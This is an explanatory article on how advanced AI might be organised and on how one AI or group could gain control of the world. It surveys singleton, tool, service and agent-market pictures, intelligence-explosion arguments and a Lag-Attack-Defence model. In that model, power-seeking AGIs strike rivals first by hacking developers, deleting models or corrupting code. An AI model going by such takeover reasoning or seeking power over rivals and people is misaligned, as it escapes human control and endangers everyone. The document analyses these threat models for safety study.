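# One AI in control, tools, cloud services or a society of agents: how advanced AI might be organised and what each arrangement means for risk

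## What are the competing pictures of advanced AI?

Researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be, partly because they picture different things. Some picture one system, or one state armed with such a system, ruling the world. Others picture software that only gives advice, a range of services that customers rent over a network, or a market in which AI programs hire one another. What people fear depends partly on which picture they start from. Someone who expects a single ruling AI will worry about its goals, while someone who expects a market of AI programs will worry about collusion between them and about who is accountable when a thousand programs contributed to the damage.

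### AGI, superintelligence, agents and alignment

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do any task people can routinely do. This is roughly the definition in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures progress with tests that psychologists designed for people, on a scale where 100% means AGI.

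*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes it from two lower levels: narrow AI, which does a single job at human level or better, and AGI, which can learn almost any intellectual task. Superintelligence could follow if AGI repeatedly improved itself. Real systems progress unevenly across abilities. The ChatGPT models in the paper's comparison did well at reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but badly at speed and at storing long-term memories.

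Older texts may use "AGI" differently. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* summarised the views of an early AI-safety group, using "AGI" to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Most people would now call that superintelligence, so a 2012 warning about AGI and a 2026 forecast about it may well concern different machines.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. A chatbot can write a holiday itinerary, and an agent can also book the flights. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also distinguish agents by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes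 looser uses of the word. Economists use "agent" to mean little more than "actor", while technical writers on AI often mean any program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps with a feedback loop. That last definition includes a route planner, so it doesn't separate systems that advise from systems that act.

General ability and autonomous action are separate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares rival definitions of AGI, including one based on psychologists' tests. Those tests do not measure autonomous action, and the definition leaves open whether answering prompts well is enough. A system might therefore count as AGI on such a test even if it has only ever answered prompts.

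*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers differ about what they are trying to align, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces many of their disputes to this. Some focus on the system's performance on particular tasks, so for them better alignment just means more reliable work. Others focus on a general system that combines many abilities in the service of a goal. In a market of agents, the market itself could also be what needs aligning, because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, agents can together produce harm that nobody could have predicted from studying each one.

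### One power at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defined a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

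This definition doesn't require AI. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine if nobody else was strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom's least obvious example is a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, those outside are worse off, so they join too. If the code also directs behaviour closely enough to coordinate the whole of world society towards shared goals, it counts as a singleton, even though there is no ruler.

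The definition is also stricter than it looks. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Similarly, a company with nearly all of the world's AI business is not a singleton as long as some government can still break it up.

Many writers today worry about the version in which a state has superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the prospect that such a state could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means the absence of any authority above states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) outlines the mechanism. The leader in the race gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and resources large enough to let it take control of the world. It then uses threats or military force to stop every other AI programme, which makes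 its dominance permanent.

A future with one dominant power is *unipolar*. A *multipolar* future has several independent powers, none of which can dominate the rest.

### Advice, services and markets

*Tool AI* makes calculations and reports the results to people, who decide and act. The standard example is a route planner, and Karnofsky used Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another road or ignore the advice. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car along the chosen route. Karnofsky proposed that even AGI could work as a tool.

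The engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), started from what AI companies were already selling: translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search. Each is a service with a bounded task. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but its task is still only to translate the text it was given. In what Drexler called *comprehensive AI services*, the range of services grows until it covers almost everything people want done, including the development of new services.

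"Service" in this sense describes what a system does, not how customers reach it. With a *cloud service*, the AI runs in the provider's data centres and customers use it over a network, so the provider can watch what they do, limit it or cut them off. If a translation model instead has *open weights*, its developer has published the trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run it unsupervised. This matters in practice because Casper and colleagues put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

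In a *society of agents*, many AI agents trade, delegate, cooperate and compete with one another and with people. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce. A coordinating agent splits up the job and sends a search agent for market news and company filings. A document specialist extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, an agent that can run code analyses the trends, and the coordinating agent writes the summary. In a developed market, agents might buy such skills from agents they haven't worked with before. General intelligence might then appear in the network even if no single agent had it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe this kind of AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

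*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how freely they exchange with the human economy. A sealed market could be used for safe experiments. A market that emerged by accident and has no boundary amounts to AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and the paper assumes that current development is leading to something close to this.

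### Four different questions

These pictures mostly answer different questions, though people often present them as rival forecasts. The singleton debate is about how many powers stand at the top, while the dispute over tools is about how much AI does without a person in between. Drexler was mainly concerned with how AI capabilities reach users, and work on agent markets mainly concerns how AI systems deal with one another.

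| Picture | How many powers stand at the top? | How much does AI do on its own? | In what form does ability reach users? | How do systems interact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Anything from nothing (a world government of people) to everything (a ruling machine) | Any form | In any way that does not threaten the power at the top |
| Tool AI | Any number | It calculates and reports; people decide and act | Any form, such as an app, a cloud service or a published model | Mostly through people, who read one system's output and decide what comes next |
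| AI services | Any number | Anything from translating a sentence to a long task by an agent | Many task-bound services, often over a network | Services call on other services |
| Society of agents | Any number | A great deal, since agents choose whom to hire and what to do | Many agents with different skills, from one provider or from thousands | They trade, delegate, cooperate and compete |

The table's definite answers are on the diagonal. Most of the other cells are either open or show only a leaning towards one answer. The table also simplifies slightly by treating the answers as independent. A market in which every agent waited for a person's approval before each step, for example, would hardly be a society of agents. Still, most combinations of answers make sense.

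### How the pictures combine

Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy by vote. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it might control only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. People living under it would see many agents trading with one another and might reasonably believe that nobody was in charge.

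Services and agents combine even more easily. Drexler treated agents as one class of product that a service provider might offer. In his account, a self-driving car is an autonomous system whose parts provide each other with services such as perception and planning. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for networks in which AI agents set the objectives and hire human specialists for narrow jobs or physical work, reversing the usual arrangement in which people set the objectives and use AI as a tool.

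Who owns advanced AI is a separate question from how it is organised. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, Centre for Future Generations, 2025) presents five fictional scenarios that vary in the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development, each with alternative endings. In one scenario, three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. In one ending, "The Agent Economy", AI agents do an estimated 40% of all cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. In the other, "Silicon Blackmail", the three companies warn that they may withdraw from Europe if the European Union tightens its data rules, and the EU backs down. Both endings start from the same services and the same owners, so knowing that AI is supplied as a range of services is not enough to tell which would follow.

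Another of their scenarios starts with many AI systems and ends with one. Advanced AI systems with clashing goals have quietly taken over the economy and the machinery of government. Because each fears open conflict with the others, they negotiate and agree to build a single successor that replaces them all and pursues a weighted compromise among their aims. In a further ending, "Multipolar World", the United States, China and the European Union monitor one another's AI while governments sharply restrict its commercial use, so several powers remain at the top and ordinary customers have rather little AI. These scenarios are invented and give no evidence about what is likely, but they do show that the combinations are coherent.

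### Why evidence does not carry over

A recent argument against one of these combinations can easily be taken to prove more than it does. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) rejects the "singleton fallacy", the belief that one company would build AGI, hold on to it through scale and an early start, and rent it to everybody else over a network. It argues that governments have never let a private company govern a technology with both civilian and military uses on its own terms, and that they keep suppliers competing in order to control them. If this is right, it is evidence against a ruling company but not against a ruling state, and a government able to control every AI company is, if anything, closer to being one. The paper also describes the more distributed order that replaces the single company as more stable, a further claim that needs its own evidence.

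The case for services has a similar limit. If Drexler is right that useful AI doesn't need self-modifying agents with open-ended goals, one way for an AI to seize power becomes less likely, but his argument doesn't settle who will own the services. He recognised this, writing that his approach highlights "questions of what humans might choose to do with their capabilities".

Casper and colleagues report that the deployment of AI agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into early 2026, when the agent software OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. This is good evidence against the expectation that AI will only ever advise, but weak evidence for a multipolar world, because having many agents doesn't necessarily mean having many independent powers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the members of a large collective of agents may all be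 copies of a single model.

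## How could one AI or one group gain control of the world?

In the standard account, one AI or group gains a lead in AI, uses it to build better AI faster than anyone else can until rivals cannot catch up, and then uses that superiority against them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that this could end in a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. Any of these steps could fail, and much of the debate is about how long each one would take.

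### How big is a decisive advantage?

Complete domination is hard to achieve and gets harder over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination is also harder than destruction, because the ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. An AI could kill most of humanity and wreck itself in the process without ever having a decisive strategic advantage.

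Historical examples of one group taking control are disputable. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that they owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. The comparison may still hold, since an AI could find human allies too, and its rise might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. The group also discussed the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941–42, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it.

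A small group would need an enormous gain in productivity to take control of the world. One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought this overstated the gain needed, because a group able to overpower the main armies wouldn't need to own most of the economy. Christiano did allow that a company could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world.

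A state needs a much smaller multiplier, since it already has an army and a tax base. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, an older essay about states racing for superintelligence, predicted a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But the first state with nuclear weapons did not take over the world, so a comparable advantage might not be enough to do so.

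### AI that improves AI

The main reason to expect such large gains is the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does AI research and so speeds up its own progress. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how a single agent might come to control everything, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's original argument. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and people would fall far behind.

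Bostrom gives an example, quoted in a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, of how accelerating progress affects a race. One project has a six-month lead. It needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the *crossover*, the point after which most further improvement comes from the AI's own work, and then only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore gets there in month 12, while its rival, which started in month 6, won't even reach the crossover until month 15. Because progress accelerated, a constant six-month lead became a huge gap in ability.

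KatjaGrace raised a difficulty with the early part of this race. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed.

### When does a lead become too large to close?

Whether one AI or group could gain control of the world depends mostly on how long its lead is, how long each round of self-improvement takes, how much each round improves the AI, and how readily intelligence turns into power.

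The first two need to be considered together, because whether a two-month lead is long depends on how long a round takes. Suppose AI research mostly means training a successor, and this takes three to six months. The table shows how many complete rounds fit into a lead, with a hypothetical one-week round for comparison.

| Time for one round | Complete rounds in a two-month lead | Complete rounds in a two-year lead |
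|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 4 |
| 3 months | 0 | 8 |
| 1 week | 8 | 104 |

If the leader is only two months ahead, its rival begins training a successor before the leader's own successor is ready. The leader then has the better model for two months, which is useful but not long enough to complete a second round. A two-year lead allows four to eight rounds, and if each round doubled the AI's ability, it would be 16 to 256 times as capable as its rival. A short lead could matter more if rounds were faster. For example, an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or rewrite the ordinary software around the model, which takes far less time than training a new one. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go.

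Doubling every round is a generous assumption, though. Suppose the first round doubles ability, the second adds 50%, the third 25%, and the percentage keeps halving. After eight rounds the leader would have about 4.7 times its original ability, and a rival four rounds behind would have about 4.2 times, so the lead would have shrunk to about 12%. If instead each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, the leader would keep pulling further ahead.

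The indirect evidence leans towards diminishing returns. Language models improve with more computing power, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying that power again. Chips and power stations also take months or years to build, however clever the AI that orders them. But computer chips improved exponentially for decades without an obviously matching growth in spending. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) goes further than most sceptics, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

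The leader must also keep its discoveries to itself, and *Paths to singleton* describes how it might fail to. Secrets leak, and rivals can copy a proven approach faster than the leader can find the next one. Renting out the AI may also be the most profitable way to use it, and rivals with money could then use the best AI available to build their own. A commercial lead would become most dangerous if a leader set on control accepted lower profits, withdrew its AI from the market and put all of it to work on self-improvement.

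A more intelligent AI would still need a way to turn its intelligence into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of Bostrom's book appears in *Superintelligence 8*, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. How long it would take to gain power depends heavily on the method. Hacking rival developers is probably the quickest, because an AI inside their systems could delete their models or quietly corrupt their code. Winning political office takes years, and making enough money to buy up the world's computing power would probably take more than a few months. An AI or group with a short lead would therefore depend heavily on cyberattacks, and on its rivals' failure to secure their computers.

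### Dominance without an explosion

A lead might also grow slowly through ordinary business. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies and tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, which encourages still wider use. Profits pay for more data centres, which bring in more profits. Either loop can widen the lead even if AI never improves itself.

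Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some runs technology spread and the follower caught up, while in others a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. Followers did much better if they responded while the gap was small. They could delay or avoid dominance built on accumulation, but intervention generally had little effect on an intelligence explosion once it had started.

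These results depend on some strong assumptions, including that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and never escapes control. The accompanying article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, acknowledges that the model has only two blocs and leaves out alliances. That omission favours the leader, because several weaker powers can combine against one that none of them could resist alone. Economic dominance also falls short of control of the world. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everyone else's.

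### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft offers the most explicit account of the final step, the attack on rivals. They imagine two AGIs. The one that comes first attacks as soon as it can, and the one that comes second builds a defence as soon as it can. Their model has four quantities, all measured in time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
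- *Lag time* is the gap between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- *Attack time* is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the first AGI's takeoff, its attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AGI is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. One power results if the attack comes first:

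takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

**attack < lag + defence**

This result is surprising, because much of the debate about AI takeover concerns how fast takeoff will be. It also conflicts with Bostrom's example, in which acceleration during takeoff makes the lead decisive. The difference comes from two simplifying assumptions in the model. Both AGIs take equally long to take off, and an attack either works completely or fails completely, however much stronger one side is. If the second AGI took a month longer to take off, that month would count as extra lag. If greater ability raised the odds of winning, the shape of takeoff would matter again, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept.

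Nobody knows the three remaining times, so the draft treats each as normally distributed, with an average and a standard deviation (a measure of spread, given in brackets). It works through two cases, shown below in days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Average of lag + defence − attack | Chance of one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | about 0.003 |

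The attacker wins whenever the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time is above zero. If the three times are independent, the variance of this margin is the sum of their variances. In the first case, the margin averages 57 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. The average is more than 17 standard deviations above zero, so the attacker practically always wins. In the second case, the margin averages −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The attacker wins only if the margin is more than about 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens roughly 3 times in 1,000.

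These extreme probabilities depend on inputs with very little uncertainty. It's hard to see how anyone could know the duration of an unprecedented attack to within a few days. If each standard deviation in the second case were half its average, the chance of ending up with one power would rise from 0.3% to about 24%.

A rougher method needs only guesses about which time is longest. If attack time is shorter than either the lag or defence time, the attacker wins whatever the third quantity is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days. This person puts a total probability of 0.92 on the orderings that guarantee one power gains control. The remaining 0.08 covers orderings that could go either way, so 0.92 is the minimum probability of that outcome.

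They tentatively think that attack time will be shorter than both the lag and the defence time, partly because hacking favours the attacker when each side can find only a few of a program's security flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker will use. The defender can gain the advantage once it has the resources to find nearly all the flaws, and AI might provide those resources.

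The draft also shows how scarce resources could prevent a takeover. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the attacker just wins, because the lag and defence together take 101. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attacker loses, because the attack takes 150 while the lag and defence take 126. Shortening both times helps the leader. If better AI halved them and left the lag unchanged, the attack would take 50 and would land before the second AGI had finished its takeoff.

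### Testing the assumptions

In the simple model the first AGI knows that it is first, but in a secretive race it might not. If it is actually second, its attack succeeds only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the other side's defence time. With the numbers from the first case, the lag and attack would take 66 days and the defence 3, so the attack would fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore also consider AGIs that weigh the odds. Suppose an AGI values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 50. If it values a failed attack at 40, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in six. If it values a failed attack at 0, the chance has to be above one in two. An AGI that is only 50% sure of being first might well attack in the first situation but has no reason to in the second. So uncertainty about who leads can prevent an attack, provided failure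 would leave the attacker much worse off than not attacking.

Additional rivals make an attack less attractive still. The attacker has to divide its resources and win every contest. With a 90% chance against each of ten rivals, and independent results, it would defeat all ten only about 35% of the time. (Rivals that share the same vulnerable software would be easier to defeat together.)

The model also assumes that the AGIs seek power, since the draft defines "AGI" as strategic and power-seeking. The 0.92 has to be multiplied by the chance that such systems come into existence and become free to act to give the probability of a takeover. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced AI would seek power in pursuit of its other goals, and say it holds only "under certain assumptions". The people in charge of an obedient AI could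 seek power instead, but they might be more cautious. A government would probably not gamble on an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed.

Even a power-seeking AI needs a reason to strike first. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* says it would have a reason under three conditions: attack is easier than defence, superior intelligence matters more than superior material resources, and an attack takes few resources to prepare. If defence were as easy as attack, the leading AI could protect itself instead of striking first. The essay says all three conditions probably hold.

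The draft's weakest assumption may be that attacks are final. It defines an attack as permanently disempowering an undefended rival, and it treats a completed defence as permanent too. Real attacks often do only partial damage. A developer with an offline copy of its model could start again, and a state could retaliate. The first strike would then start a longer conflict, in which industry and allies might matter more than a lead of a few weeks.

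The AGIs in this model also cannot avoid a fight by bargaining. The draft argues that the weaker side gains nothing from concessions if the stronger side can take them and attack anyway. But AIs might be able to make promises that they cannot break. *Paths to singleton* suggests that a conqueror could modify its own goals so that it spent part of the combined resources on what the loser wanted. A weaker AI might accept this rather than be destroyed, and there would still be only one power at the end, but without a war.

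Finally, the model leaves out what people might do. They could decide not to build power-seeking AGI, or find ways to detect and disable such systems. Engineers could also repair security flaws before a rival AGI can defend itself, which the draft counts as a shorter defence time. In the first worked case, however, the attack arrives 54 days before the second AGI's takeoff ends, so even an instant defence by that AGI would be useless and only protection people had already put in place would help.

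An AGI that had disabled every rival AGI would still face governments with conventional and nuclear forces, so it would not yet have world domination as Bostrom defines it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their model, which draws on cybersecurity, fits that conflict poorly, since it would be much more like a conventional war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein analyses such a conflict as a failure of bargaining. People would find it hard to measure what the AI could do or understand how it reasoned, and neither side could easily trust the other to keep a deal. They might then go to war even though both would have preferred a settlement.

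## How likely is a single dominant power?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a single company is unlikely to pull far ahead of the others, because the leading developers are closely matched and ideas spread quickly between them. A single dominant state is harder to rule out, since one country has produced every frontier model since 2023. A single power could also emerge more slowly, such as through a merger or a treaty, and the race between companies is weak evidence about how likely that is.

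### Many small innovations or a few big ones?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a blog debate on this question from late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve those same tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

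The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without gaining a dominant position. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed this outcome. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, no small team can get far ahead on its own.

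Hanson also thought leaders were finding it harder to keep their gains. Early humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking land, and half from their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Hanson attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily. Three events are a small sample, and he called them a "useful, if weak" guide.

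Yudkowsky compared AI with the arrival of human intelligence instead. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, so a modest change in design can have enormous effects. He thought intelligence depended mostly on a few deep insights about architecture (the general design of a mind). The human brain's slowness and visible flaws suggested to him that an AI could go well beyond it just by correcting them. He also pointed out that AI projects of the time wrote most of their own code and borrowed little, so they resembled separate species more than trading partners.

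Hanson replied that a flaw can be easy to see but hard to fix. He could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy, for example, without knowing how to make a car. He thought humans beat chimpanzees mainly because language let them share what they learned, so even this case was about the spread of innovations.

They also disagreed about speed. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that an AI could grow from insignificance to world domination in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that reaching the critical point might take years, and that his argument would hold even if the explosion itself took two years. Hanson said the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

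In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky raised the argument that whoever could run software copies of human brains 10% faster than their rivals would soon control the whole market for them. He then cited a study in which factories' productivity varied by a factor of five, yet the least efficient still took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that the argument would not hold "in real life", but only because markets are inefficient. Hanson accepted that a local intelligence explosion was possible and that somebody should be working on it.

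Later developments have favoured Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. Hanson had some hope for Cyc, a huge database of logically connected facts, and Yudkowsky had none. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, lists this among the disagreements that are relatively easy to judge, and modern language models, which learn from raw text, have borne Yudkowsky out. But those models also depend on vast amounts of data and computing power, as Hanson expected. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, evidence of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a good candidate, but Google researchers published it in 2017 and their rivals built on it. Even a big insight gives its discoverer only a short lead if everyone else can read about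 it, so Hanson's point about leaks may matter more than his point about size.

### How close the leaders are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to an Epoch researcher's count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months. The count understates how long companies lead, because it includes changes where a company's new model overtakes its own old one.

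People who compare answers from the leading companies' models see little difference between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a website where people vote between models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings are modelled on those in chess. By the standard chess formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people would prefer its model about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was 79 points behind Anthropic, so people would prefer DeepSeek's model to Anthropic's about 39% of the time. These votes may not reflect differences that matter for power, because most people's questions don't test whether a model can do AI research or break into a computer network.

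Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges around those scores overlap, so the exact gap is unclear. The gap isn't steadily closing. On Stanford's measure, the best closed model's lead over the best open one fell to 0.5% in August 2024 but had risen to 3.3% by March 2026.

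If each round of self-improvement takes three to six months, a four-month lead amounts to roughly one round, which is unlikely to be decisive. The gap between countries has lasted longer. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14.

### Leads that nobody outside can see

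These comparisons mostly cover models that companies have released. A company could keep its best model for its own use. If it was six months ahead and waited six months before each release, it would appear level with its rivals.

In April 2026, R&D World reported that Anthropic did not plan to release its Mythos model publicly, although by the company's own figures the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks. The next day Meta launched Muse Spark. A public ranking put models from Google and OpenAI joint first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 third and Muse Spark fourth. Anyone judging by that ranking would have thought Anthropic was behind Google and OpenAI.

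Anthropic published the results, so its rivals knew about Mythos, but a company hoping to dominate might keep such results secret. Rivals may also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the public one. A hidden lead would matter most if the company was using its model to speed up its own research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show whether this is happening.

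### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Evidence from inside the companies is mostly self-reported. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects much of it. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

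Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such gains are large enough for progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of the links in this loop is greater than one:

**return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1**

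Each term is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They put the first at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They put the third at about 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and ECI scores. The middle term must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

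This figure comes from a year's progress, which triples the efficiency of algorithms and so adds about 7 ECI points. If the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing, those 7 points alone would have to triple research productivity to maintain the pace, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

The actual productivity gain per point appears to be less than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If engineers' productivity has risen fourfold since then, the gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold rise is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point is rising.

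The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One cited estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. A fourfold productivity gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain, about 4% a point, would not. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

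Physical limits would also slow an AI that thought of ideas faster, because it would still have to wait for chips to test them. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A list of Hanson's arguments quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser includes the related point that hardware progress seems to drive progress in algorithms. Chips need data centres, and at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, partly because of local opposition.

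Acceleration might also be limited to a few fields. AI can easily test its own improvements in programming and mathematics, so it may advance quickly there while remaining worse at messier work such as diplomacy or running a factory. Programming skill alone might be enough to carry out an attack, but ruling would require much more.

Even self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily produce a single power. In the 2011 debate, Hanson accepted that growth could become much faster across the world, and disputed only that it would happen in one place. If several companies reached the threshold within weeks of one another, they could all speed up. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in technical skill could then become a large difference in power.

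### Routes that need no sudden leap

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that even a slow takeoff can give someone a decisive strategic advantage. One reason, as in Bostrom's example of a six-month lead, is that faster progress makes the same lead worth more. If everyone advanced ten times as fast as today, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's rate. But the follower's AI would also help it catch up, so the lead might shrink to a few weeks. The argument works only if AI speeds up copying less than it speeds up invention.

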